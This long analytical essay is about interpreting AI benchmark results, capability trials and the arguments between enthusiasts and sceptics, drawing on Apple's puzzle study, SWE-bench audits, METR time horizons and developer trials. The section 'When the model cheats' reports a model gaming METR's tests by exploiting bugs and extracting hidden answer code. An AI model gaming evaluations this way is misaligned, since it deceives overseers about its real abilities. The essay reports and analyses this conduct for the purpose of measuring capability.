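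An enthusiast who dismisses failures without naming an obstacle is in effect claiming that a capable system rarely passes. But even if a capable system passes only 1% of the time and an incapable one never does, 300 independent failures should lower a 50% belief that the system is capable to about 5%. An enthusiast who won't accept this is making a claim that no test could check. So is a sceptic who attributes every success to leaked answers.

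### *The Illusion of Thinking*

In June 2025 a group at Apple published a failure that people argued about for months. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, tested reasoning models, which write out a long train of thought before they answer. To avoid contaminated mathematics benchmarks, they used four puzzles whose size they could vary:

- In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of n disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves.
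- In Checker Jumping, n red and n blue checkers swap sides along a line with one empty space, in at least (n + 1)² − 1 moves.
- In River Crossing, n actors and their n agents cross in a small boat, and no actor may be with somebody else's agent unless their own agent is there.
- In Blocks World, the player rearranges stacks of blocks.

The models included Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini. They attempted each size of puzzle 25 times, and a program checked every move. On small puzzles, ordinary models did as well as reasoning models or better. On medium ones the reasoning models did better, and beyond a certain size both kinds solved none. Near that size the reasoning models' reasoning began to get shorter, although they had plenty of their text allowance left. Giving them the solution method for the Tower of Hanoi did not help. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that current approaches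 may be meeting "fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning".

Lawsen (2025) replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a comment written mostly by the AI model Claude Opus. He objected that the solutions to some of the puzzles were too long to write out. A 15-disk Tower of Hanoi takes 32,767 moves, or about 328,000 tokens at ten per move, and the models were limited to 64,000. In someone else's replication, a model had stopped partway, writing "to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here". When Lawsen instead asked several models for a short program that prints the 15-disk solution, they nearly always got it right.

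He also noticed that some of the River Crossing puzzles had no solution. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) reports that a boat with k places can bring n pairs across if and only if k is at least 4 or n is at most 2k − 1. A boat with three places can therefore take at most five pairs, but Apple's tests included puzzles with six or more. A perfect solver and an incompetent one both score zero on an impossible puzzle, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the failure is not evidence about ability. The same is true of a puzzle whose solution exceeds the text limit.

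Lawsen admitted that he had run too few trials for firm statistics and that his first version contained an error. He also admitted that most models' accuracy collapsed before nine disks, well within the limit, and suggested that they were choosing to stop early. The sceptic's argument also applies to his programming test, because the models had probably seen programs for the Tower of Hanoi, a standard exercise, in training.

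In a revised version, Shojaee and colleagues dropped the Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks and the River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs, but kept their conclusion. They wrote that with eight disks, models typically made their first wrong move around move 40 of 255. Neither a text limit nor a decision to be brief explains a wrong move that early. Supplying the method also didn't help with Checker Jumping, a less familiar puzzle. Models mostly failed the 11-move River Crossing puzzle with three pairs, although Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost always solved the 31-move Tower of Hanoi with five disks. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that larger River Crossing puzzles are scarce on the web, so models may not have seen many of them in training.

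*A model of errors in transformers* (2026) reproduced the collapse by asking models for the first moves of a ten-disk Tower of Hanoi, with the disks' labels scrambled so that the models could not recite a memorised answer. Accuracy fell along the curve that the paper predicts if small random errors build up, and the paper takes this as evidence against a failure of reasoning. Shojaee and colleagues had ruled out one source of randomness, the partly random choice of each next token, by showing that DeepSeek-R1 did slightly worse without it. But errors could still build up inside the model's calculations.

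So the models of early 2025 knew how to solve the Tower of Hanoi but could not carry out the method by hand for a few hundred moves. Many people would also make a mistake somewhere in 255 moves, and that wouldn't show that they can't reason. The three-pair River Crossing is better evidence for Apple's conclusion, because a solution of 11 moves leaves little room for small errors to build up. Establishing a "fundamental" barrier would take much more evidence than the results of a handful of models on four puzzles, which the Apple group itself calls a narrow slice of reasoning tasks.

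### Coding tests that misjudged both successes and failures

SWE-bench Verified was for a long time the standard test of how well AI systems write software. It consists of 500 real problems from public software projects. The model reads a description of each problem and changes the code, and hidden tests determine whether it passes. By early 2026, the best score had taken six months to rise from 74.9% to 80.9%, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models' limitations.

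OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a review of 138 problems that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them. For 35.5% of the problems, the tests rejected correct solutions because they required details that the description didn't mention, such as a function called "get_annotation". For another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that nobody had asked for. The faulty problems make up about 16% of the whole benchmark, so an excellent programmer who had never seen the answers would struggle to score much above 84%.

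The successes were suspect too. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One required a setting called "edit_only", which the description did not explicitly ask for, and the model's written reasoning mentioned the software release that introduced the setting. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google about the benchmark. All three could reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of the description for some problems. A second model checked that GPT-5's questions had not given away too much.

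A good programmer who doesn't know the answer to a faulty problem of this kind nearly always fails it, while a poor one who has memorised the answer may pass. A pass is therefore evidence of contamination, and a failure is almost no evidence about ability. The 31 problems are about 6% of the benchmark, which is as much as the best score rose over those six months, but this doesn't prove that contamination caused the rise. Because OpenAI had picked problems that were difficult for its model, the audit doesn't show how many of the other 362 are faulty.

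OpenAI recommended a replacement, SWE-bench Pro. The next day an independent reviewer published *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, which examined 100 of the benchmark's problems. Many of the tests barely checked the required feature, and one required a wrong answer because it treated "is not one of" as "is one of". OpenAI later did its own audit and withdrew the recommendation. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, its automated review flagged 27.4% of the 731 public problems as broken, and its engineers flagged 34.1%.

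The best score on those problems had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If at least 27.4% were broken, the best model must have passed broken problems amounting to nearly 8% of the benchmark. Lenient tests could explain some of these passes, and copying could explain others. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes.

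### One model with two scores

OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, and the ARC Prize Foundation tested it on its ARC-AGI-3 benchmark with two harnesses. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a best score of 62.7% with the standard harness, which gives every company's model the same simple interface and carries forward only the notes the model writes. The best score was 99.9% with a harness that, like OpenAI's own products, keeps the model's private reasoning and summarises long records.

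Memory affected Astra's score more than thinking time did. Astra scored 96.7% with the second harness and no extra reasoning, but 17.5% with the standard harness and a low reasoning setting. Someone who had seen only the lower score could have concluded that the model was poor at learning new games.

The two best scores are both successes, but they support different claims. The 99.9% shows that a system built around Astra can learn almost all of these games, and with that harness it used fewer moves than the median human player on 96% of the levels. The 62.7% is the score to compare with those of other models. Much of the press instead compared the 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that TNW made this mistake in its launch coverage. The fair comparison, 62.7% against 7.8%, still shows a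 large improvement in a few months.

The larger success still counts, but the result with the standard harness raises the question of how much of the improvement came from the model and how much from the software around it. ARC Prize will publish both kinds of score from now on. It calls Astra a step change but does not claim that Astra has human-level general intelligence, because the games, unlike most of the world, have fixed rules and clear goals.

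### When the model cheats

When METR tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, the model often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test or using forbidden strategies instead of solving the task as intended. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR (2026) detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same harness, and the 50% time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR counted the cheating.

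| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | more than 270 hours | Not reported |

METR usually counts cheating as failure, which can underestimate a model that could have solved the task honestly but found a quicker way. Counting it as success credits the model with an ability it may not have, because finding the hidden answer takes some skill, but not the skill the task was meant to measure. Excluding these attempts left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most for the estimate. The upper end of the estimate's interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work.

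METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It also thinks the wording of its instructions may affect how often models cheat, so its elicitation may be part of the problem. It still concluded, based on the long-term trend and on other test scores that OpenAI supplied, that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models at software and research work.

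## Fast progress and immaturity as answers to different questions

METR's three figures for GPT-5.6 Sol were far apart, but they were all estimates of one quantity, its 50% time horizon. In arguments about AI progress, people use results like this as evidence about four quantities:

- The level of ability is how hard a task a system can do at a given time.
- The rate of improvement is how quickly that level rises from one system to the next.
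- Reliability is how often a system succeeds at a kind of task that it can sometimes do.
- Usefulness in real work is how much time, money or quality people gain from a system after all the costs of using it.

An enthusiast who calls progress fast and a sceptic who calls the technology immature can both be right about the same system. The first claim is about the rate of improvement, while the second is usually about reliability or usefulness.

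### A system that improves fast and still fails

Suppose a job takes a person 60 minutes and has 20 steps, and a mistake at any step ruins the whole job. Each year a new AI model gets more of the steps right. A person who uses the model spends some time instructing it and checking its work, and does the whole job by hand if the model has failed.

| Model | Success at each step | Success at the whole job | Average time if instructing and checking take 10 minutes | Average time if they take 25 minutes |
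|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 80% | 1% | 69 minutes | 84 minutes |
| Year 2 | 90% | 12% | 63 minutes | 78 minutes |
| Year 3 | 95% | 36% | 48 minutes | 63 minutes |

If mistakes are independent, the success rate on the whole job rises about 31-fold in two years, which is fast progress. The third model still fails at nearly two jobs in three, so it is also unreliable.

Whether a model is useful depends on how long its work takes to check. If checking takes 10 minutes, a model saves time when it succeeds at more than 17% of jobs, and only the third model does that. If checking takes 25 minutes, a model has to succeed at more than 42% of jobs, so all three make the person slower. In that case, someone who measured only the time taken would find no benefit in any of the three years and could easily miss that the models had improved.

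### A trial with experienced programmers

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial in which METR measured usefulness directly between February and June 2025. METR recruited 16 programmers who regularly contribute to large open-source projects and paid them $150 an hour. The developers had worked on their projects for five years on average, and the projects averaged more than a million lines of code.

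Each developer listed real tasks from their own project, such as bugs to fix, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then decided whether they could use AI on each task. Some earlier studies had counted lines of code or completed pieces of work, which can go up without anyone getting more done. Defining the tasks before the toss avoided this problem. The 246 tasks took two hours on average. When developers could use AI, they mostly chose Cursor Pro, a code editor with AI built in, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best models at the time.

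| Source of the estimate | Effect of allowing AI on completion time |
|---|---|
| Developers' forecast beforehand | 24% less |
| Forecast of 34 economics experts | 39% less |
| Forecast of 54 machine learning experts | 38% less |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | 20% less |
| Measured result | 19% more |

The measured result, 19% more time, has a confidence interval of 2% to 39%, according to METR (2026). The raw averages differed by 34%, but the tasks randomly assigned to AI happened to be slightly harder, and the 19% figure adjusts for that.

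The developers were fairly good at predicting which tasks would take longer, with a correlation of about 0.6 between their forecasts and the actual times. But they were wrong about whether AI would help, and after finishing the work they still believed that it had. The experts were further off than the developers, even though METR offered them up to $50 or $100 for an accurate forecast.

Becker and colleagues labelled 143 hours of screen recordings to see how developers spent their time. With AI, developers spent a smaller share of it writing code and looking things up, and a larger share writing prompts, waiting, checking the AI's output and doing nothing visible. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. As in the example above, a tool that often fails can take more time than it saves.

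Becker and colleagues also considered 20 possible explanations for the slowdown. They found evidence for five:

- The developers were too optimistic about AI.
- They knew their projects very well, which left less room for AI to help.
- The projects were large and complex.
- The AI tools were unreliable.
- The tools lacked unwritten knowledge that the developers had.

They found evidence against six other explanations, such as cheating and the use of outdated models, and the evidence on the remaining nine was unclear. The trial was too small to measure how much each explanation contributed.

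### What the trial justified

Becker and colleagues cautioned that the slowdown they measured does not show that AI fails to help programmers in other settings, and that it is consistent with large time savings on new projects or unfamiliar code. It also does not show that later models would fail to help the same developers, or that the same models would fail with better elicitation. They had early evidence that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, working alone, could often write the core of a solution for these projects, though it usually left out documentation or tests. In the same paper, they described this as immense progress over one or two years.

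In one online discussion, a commenter went further, arguing that the result generalises well and that AI would slow down all but the least competent programmers doing the most standard work. One of the 16 developers had opened the discussion by saying that models had become much more capable since February, and that anyone still citing the result in three months would be making a mistake. Another commenter accused him of looking for reasons to dismiss a study that had shown his memory to be wrong.

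The trial is strong evidence that the forecasts were wrong. Even the end of the interval most favourable to AI, a 2% increase in time, is 26 percentage points from the developers' forecast and 40 from the machine learning experts' forecast. The trial is weaker evidence that AI slowed the developers down, because 2% is close to no effect. It is also good evidence that people can't tell how much time AI saves them, since the developers' estimates were still wrong by about 40 points after weeks of use.

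The trial is not evidence of slow progress, because one trial at one time can't measure a rate of improvement. Enthusiasts who had predicted large time savings for experts in early 2025 should have admitted the mistake, but the result didn't contradict those who had predicted only that models would improve quickly. Sceptics could fairly say that high benchmark scores had not yet led to time savings for these developers, but they would need to give a date for "not yet" to count as a prediction.

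### The trial that developers did not want to join

In August 2025 METR began a larger trial with newer tools. Ten of the original developers and 47 new ones completed more than 800 tasks. METR published its estimates in February 2026.

| Trial | Developers | Effect of allowing AI on completion time | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 16 | 19% more | 2% more to 39% more |
| Late 2025 | 10 from the first trial | 18% less | 38% less to 9% more |
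| Late 2025 | 47 new | 4% less | 15% less to 9% more |

Both new intervals are consistent with no effect. Taken at face value, the estimates suggest that AI had begun to save the original developers time, but METR called them an unreliable signal and said the true savings were probably larger.

More developers refused to take part because they did not want to do half of their tasks without AI. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably added to the refusals. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One developer said he avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without it. Another did none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI.

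A made-up case shows how much this can matter. Suppose a developer has 100 tasks that each take an hour by hand. AI makes no difference to 70 of them and cuts the other 30 to 15 minutes each. Across all 100 tasks, AI cuts the total time by 22.5%. If the developer holds back 20 of the 30 tasks that AI speeds up, even a perfectly run trial on the remaining 80 will measure a cut of only about 9%.

Measuring time had also become harder, because some developers worked on something else while an AI agent ran and could not say how long the first task had taken.

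The refusals are some evidence that AI had become useful, but not proof, because the developers in the first trial also believed that AI was saving them time, and they were wrong. Some of them said that working with AI took less effort, which is a good reason to prefer it even if it isn't faster. Largely because of its conversations with developers, METR thought it likely that AI was saving them more time in early 2026 than a year before, but it considered the later trial very weak evidence of how much more.

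### The gap between 50% and 80% time horizons

Most people who argue about the speed of AI progress cite benchmark trends rather than trials, most famously METR's chart of time horizons. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* describes researchers and investors studying the chart for signs that the boom is slowing or speeding up, or "merely that it confirms what they already believed".

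In May 2026, METR added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to the chart at about 16 hours. Gary Marcus, a longstanding critic of language models, objected in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that the figure is for 50% success. A programmer whose work failed half the time would soon lose the job. Marcus argued that reliability is the main problem with language models and that a 50% standard does not measure it.

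At 80% success, the horizons are much shorter. GPT-5's was 25 minutes, compared with 2 hours and 17 minutes at 50%, as tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, reported. Both figures come from one fitted curve, which has the form

log-odds of success = β × log₂(50% horizon ÷ task length)

The steepness β is how much the log-odds of success rise each time the task length halves. An 80% chance of success means odds of 4 to 1, which GPT-5's curve reaches about two and a half halvings from its 50% horizon. Odds of 99 to 1 need about eight halvings, so the same curve would put GPT-5's 99% horizon at roughly half a minute. METR does not publish a 99% horizon because measuring it would require many more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result.

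If β stays the same from one model to the next, the horizons at every success rate double equally fast. A stricter standard then delays when models reach a given task length but does not slow the trend. For a curve like GPT-5's, requiring 80% success instead of 50% delays that date by two and a half doublings, which is 10 months if horizons double every four months and 17 months if they double every seven. If the standard is 99% instead of 50%, the delay is nearly three years at the faster rate and nearly five at the slower one.

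METR expects horizons at higher success rates to follow a similar trend, because the 50% and 80% trends have been similar so far. Marcus replies in effect that nobody has the data at 95% or 99%, and he is right. The similarity is also weaker evidence than it appears, because METR's curve has too few parameters to fit the high and low success rates separately, as METR (2026) explains in a note on the limits of time horizons. If a model gets better at very long tasks, the fitted curve can flatten, and the estimated 80% horizon can fall even if the model is no worse at short tasks.

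Even so, a low 80% horizon may not stay low for long. One commenter under tdo's post took GPT-5's 25-minute horizon as strong evidence against the forecasting model behind *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast progress. That model's curve reached four hours by the end of 2025, and the commenter doubted that any AI model that year would have eight times GPT-5's horizon. METR's chart now shows Claude Mythos Preview at about four hours, in early 2026. METR revised its set of tasks in the meantime, so the comparison is rough, but the curve seems to have been wrong by months rather than years.

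*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis from late 2026, suggests that the rate of improvement is easier to measure than the level of ability. METR treats the human time for each task as exactly known, although some times come from a few attempts or from a guess. When the reanalysis allowed for this uncertainty, the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, while a consistent error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. The level is even less certain for the best models. METR estimated a horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*).

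A steady doubling time does not mean that each doubling is an equal gain in ability. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

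### Naam's case from company data

In November 2026 the writer Ramez Naam argued in *The Real World vs the Graphs* that such charts are badly misleading about real work. OpenAI and Google had published data on how often AI agents succeed at tasks that the companies' own researchers give them. From this data, Naam estimated an 80% horizon of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous or impossible tasks and for faults in the agents' tools.

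People commonly extrapolate METR's chart using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one number. Naam calculated that this method predicts 80% horizons 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. He found that the original *AI 2027* scenario was too high by a factor of more than 100. He also argued that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's 80% horizon rose much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predicted. He attributed much of the gap to selection, since benchmarks need tasks that a computer can mark, and those tend to be tidier than real ones.

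Part of the gap comes from how people measure task length. METR times generally skilled programmers who are new to the task, while a researcher at OpenAI who knows the code may do the same work up to ten times as fast. Naam accepts this. If the researcher is a full ten times as fast, 33-fold and 41-fold gaps shrink to about 3-fold and 4-fold, or around two doublings.

His claim about growth is harder to assess. The top two rows of this table show OpenAI's success rates for March and October 2026, as reported in TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*. The bottom two rows are rough estimates made by drawing the kind of curve METR uses through each month's pair of success rates.

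| OpenAI's agents | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success at tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success at tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 50% horizon doubles about every five months, which is close to METR's trend, while the 80% horizon hardly changes. The agents got much better at long tasks without becoming much more dependable on short ones. An enthusiast and a sceptic could each cite this table honestly. The 80% figures are fragile because they come from extending the curve far below two hours. If the 35% had been 33%, October's 80% horizon would be 24 minutes.

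OpenAI warns that the success rates depend on more than the quality of the models. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report on the same data, notes that OpenAI's staff may have changed which tasks they give to agents as the agents improved. The figures understate the improvement if staff now hand over harder tasks of the same length, but overstate it if staff have learned which tasks agents do well.

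### How METR and the AI Futures Project answer

METR and the AI Futures Project did not write their best answers to this argument as replies to Naam, and METR concedes much of it. METR (2026) notes that the tasks in one of its main sets are all self-contained, whereas most human work that takes months needs collaboration. METR has no tasks that involve back-and-forth with a person, so it can't say whether a model with a three-year horizon could replace someone on a three-year project. It has also found that agents do much worse when people judge their work as a whole than when a program runs tests on it.

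On the day Naam's essay appeared, METR published an update with longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add in the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models were weaker where the work required judgement. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful.

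The AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, allowed for a gap between benchmarks and real work from the start. *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* describes one of the project's methods, which is to estimate when AI will reach the top of a research benchmark and then add the time needed to get from there to handling real tasks at the leading company. On this view, a large gap pushes the forecast date back but doesn't refute the forecast. The disagreement with Naam is then about whether the gap is closing. If his claim that it is widening held up, it would be a serious problem for the forecast.

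In November 2026 the project's members nevertheless shortened their forecasts. Eli Lifland moved his median date for an AI that outperforms the best human AI researchers from about 2030 to 2027, according to the blogger thezvi in *Quickly, There's No Time*. The project's largest single reason was METR's 11-week study of Anthropic. The study's main finding, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, was that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8, on the company's own version of the capabilities index. METR judged that AI assistance was responsible for most of the acceleration by October 2026.

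This is evidence of a faster rate of improvement, but it doesn't answer Naam's point about reliability in real work. Lorica notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, and that the estimate falls to 1.4 when it includes other companies' models. Outsiders also can't fully check the estimate. METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's staff told METR that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, but the developer trial is a reason to give that number little weight.

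On present evidence, Naam is right that benchmark horizons greatly overstate how long a real task people can safely leave to an AI agent. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) supports this. Epoch AI tried six models, including the top two on its capabilities index, on its own staff's work, and none met the standard it expects of an employee. Naam's case that real-world progress is slow is weaker, because it relies on one company's data from a few months in which the mix of tasks may have changed.

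The agents can be useful despite their low reliability. OpenAI asked 101 of its research staff what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months, and the median answer was 40% of their team or 30% of its computing power. In October the median researcher's agents cost about $2,400 a day at list prices. The staff could be overestimating the benefit, as METR's developers did. But an agent that fails at half of its longer tasks can still be worth having if failures are easy to spot and the agent can try again while the researcher does something else.

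### Capability and economic change

A system can be useful to AI researchers and still be far from changing the economy. Companies have to trust a system before they give it work, and *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* argues that a new record on METR's chart won't be enough to persuade them. Capabilities can therefore improve quickly while the economy changes slowly, and the two need separate predictions.

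Suppose a forecaster gives an 80% chance that within two years AI agents will be able to do most of the routine work of an accounts department. If they can, the forecaster thinks there is a 25% chance that most large companies will be using them for it by then, and if they can't, a 5% chance. The overall chance of wide use is

0.80 × 25% + 0.20 × 5% = 21%

If two years pass without wide use, the forecaster's belief that the agents are capable should fall only from 80% to 76%. If a convincing test shows that the agents are capable, the forecast of wide use should rise only from 21% to 25%. Anyone who cites slow adoption as proof of weak AI, or a benchmark record as proof of a coming economic boom, is assuming a much closer link between capability and adoption. They could state that link in advance by giving one probability of wide use if the agents are capable and another if they are not.

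## How people generalise from one AI success or mistake

Most people base their beliefs about AI on a few results they have seen or heard about, then extend those beliefs to tasks they have never seen a system attempt. They do the same with other people, usually with good reason, since somebody who can solve an olympiad problem can nearly always do long division.

AI systems follow this pattern less reliably. A system has what researchers call a jagged frontier when it succeeds at tasks that are hard for people but fails at tasks that are easy for them. People will misjudge such a system if they assume that what is hard or easy for people is also hard or easy for the system, an assumption called human projection.

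### What human projection predicts

*Human Learning about AI* (Dreyfuss and Raux, 2025) describes projection with a simple model. The observer assumes that every system has a single level of ability and every task a single level of difficulty. Test designers use such models, known as item response theory, to grade students. In these models, success is stronger evidence of high ability when the task is hard, and failure is stronger evidence of low ability when the task is easy.

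The error comes from using the wrong scale of difficulty for AI:

perceived difficulty for the AI = λ × difficulty for people + (1 − λ) × actual difficulty for the AI

The number λ is the degree of projection. When λ is 0, the observer judges the AI by the AI's own pattern of strengths and weaknesses, and when λ is 1, the observer judges it entirely by the human pattern.

Suppose strong students solve 90% of easy problems and 50% of hard ones, while weak students solve 50% and 10%. Suppose also that both kinds are equally hard for AI systems, so strong systems solve 75% of each and weak systems solve 25%. An observer initially thinks there is a 50% chance that a certain system is strong, then sees one result.

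| Result | Belief using the students' figures | Belief using the AI systems' figures |
|---|---|---|
| Success at a hard problem | 83% | 75% |
| Success at an easy problem | 64% | 75% |
| Failure at a hard problem | 36% | 25% |
| Failure at an easy problem | 17% | 25% |

An observer who projects overreacts to successes on hard tasks and mistakes on easy ones, and underreacts to successes on easy tasks and mistakes on hard ones. The olympiad medal was a success on a hard task and the "strawberry" miscount was a mistake on an easy one, so projection would lead people to overreact to both. It doesn't explain why enthusiasts dwell on the medal and sceptics on the miscount.

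### Predicting ChatGPT's maths results

Dreyfuss and Raux tested ChatGPT 3.5 on 414 multiple-choice maths problems from an international school test, ranging from fourth grade to high school. They measured each problem's difficulty by the share of adults recruited online who got it wrong. The adults solved 67% of the problems on average, and ChatGPT solved 82%. ChatGPT missed about a fifth of the problems at every level of difficulty, so knowing how hard a problem was for people barely helped predict whether ChatGPT would solve it.

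Then 911 participants predicted ChatGPT's results, and 222 others predicted a randomly chosen person's. Neither group knew about the other. Each participant tried ten problems and gave the percentage chance that ChatGPT, or the other person, had solved each one. Accurate predictions earned a small bonus.

| Prediction | ChatGPT | Random person |
|---|---|---|
| Average over all problems | 80% | 64% |
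| Easiest problems | about 90% | about 85% |
| Hardest problems | about 65% | about 30% |

On average, participants' estimates of ChatGPT's performance were almost exactly right, but they overestimated it on easy problems and underestimated it on hard ones.

As problems got harder, participants' predictions of success fell only half as steeply for ChatGPT as for a person. This might mean that people only partly project human difficulty onto AI, but Dreyfuss and Raux suggest another explanation, that participants thought ChatGPT was better at maths than most people. Among the tenth of participants with the highest opinion of the other person, predictions for that person fell about as gently as those for ChatGPT.

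To measure how people learn from a result, the experiment continued in three steps:

1. Participants gave the chance that ChatGPT had solved a particular hard problem.
2. They saw whether ChatGPT had solved a different problem, which was either very easy or very hard for people.
3. They gave the chance for the first problem again.

Both of the model's predictions held among the 809 participants in this part who judged ChatGPT. Success at one of the hardest problems raised their belief by roughly 13 points more than success at one of the easiest, judging by the fitted slope. A mistake on an easy problem lowered it by only about 5 points more than a mistake on a hard one. The evidence that people overreact to hard successes is therefore stronger than the evidence that they overreact to easy mistakes. One possible reason is that the problem in the first step was always hard. People may generalise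 more readily between similar problems, so a mistake on an easy problem may have less effect on what they expect on a hard one.

ChatGPT 3.5, now a very old model, answered these problems in August 2023. Its age doesn't affect the finding that people rely on human difficulty, which comes from the participants' predictions. But relying on it misled them because the model's mistakes had little to do with human difficulty, and that may not hold for newer models. On software tasks, current models fail more often at tasks that take people longer, which is why METR can fit its time horizons. On the visual puzzles mentioned earlier, though, even the best model failed at most of what people found easy. Projecting human difficulty onto AI may therefore be a fair guide to some kinds of work and a very bad guide to others.

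Dreyfuss and Raux allow that projection may be rational. A person who knows little about how a system works has few better ways to predict what it can do, and learning about each kind of task separately would take much longer.

### Choosing between a person and an AI

Dreyfuss and Raux tested whether people stop projecting once they have seen enough results. Participants chose a person or an AI to solve each of 60 maths problems, and learned after each one whether their choice had succeeded. People solved 78% of the easy problems and 23% of the hard ones, while the AI solved 66% of both. At the end, participants chose who would do ten more problems of each kind.

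The best choice was to give the easy problems to people and the hard ones to the AI, for an expected 14.4 correct answers out of 20. Giving everything to the AI would yield 13.2. But somebody who projects completely wouldn't choose the split, because they would infer that an AI that beats people at hard problems has more ability and should beat them at easy problems too.

Dreyfuss and Raux also varied how human the AI seemed. For 59 participants, it was called Morgan, had a human-like logo and typed out its answers. For another 58, the instructions described it impersonally as a "black box". In the Morgan group, 34% gave everything to the AI, compared with 15% in the black-box group. The best choice was also less common in the Morgan group, at 55% compared with 73%.

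These groups are small. The 34% is about 20 people, and the 15% is about 9. An earlier run with about 150 people in each group also found less over-adoption with the black box, but participants did not make the best choice more often. Dreyfuss and Raux concluded that many participants had misjudged which problems were harder for people, so they repeated the experiment with the labels "grade school" and "high school". The 73% comes from this repeat. More than half of the participants chose the split even with Morgan, so complete projection can describe only a minority of them.

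### Strange mistakes by a parenting chatbot

The third experiment used Dewey, a chatbot on the parenting website ParentData.org. Dewey responds to each question by picking from a set of answers that people have checked, so its typical mistake is to give a good answer to a different question. When parents asked which brand of car seat to buy, one useless answer explained where in the car to install the seat, a misunderstanding that a person might also have. Another discussed brands of baby food, which a person would be unlikely to do.

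Dreyfuss and Raux found five pairs of real conversations in which parents had rated both answers as equally useless, but one as a much more understandable mistake. They then showed 905 current or expecting parents three good answers followed by two useless ones. About half of the parents saw useless answers that were understandable mistakes, and the rest saw strange ones.

Strange mistakes reduced the parents' estimates of Dewey's accuracy by 80% more than understandable ones did, and their trust by 75% more. At the end, parents could choose a link to the chatbot or to a list of articles. The chatbot was chosen by 39% of those who had seen strange mistakes and 49% of the others. Over the next three weeks, 1.3% of those who had seen strange mistakes used it (about 6 people), compared with 3.3% of the others (about 15). Because these numbers are so small, this difference is weaker evidence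 than the choice of link.

Both groups judged the same chatbot, so its quality can't explain the difference between them. The result doesn't depend on ChatGPT 3.5 or on maths.

### Which results people generalise from

All of these participants judged one kind of task. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) studied how people generalise across subjects. They collected 18,972 examples, with questions from 79 benchmark tasks in areas such as law, mathematics, literature and logical reasoning. In each example, a person estimated the chance that a language model would answer one question correctly, saw how a model had answered another question, and could then revise the estimate.

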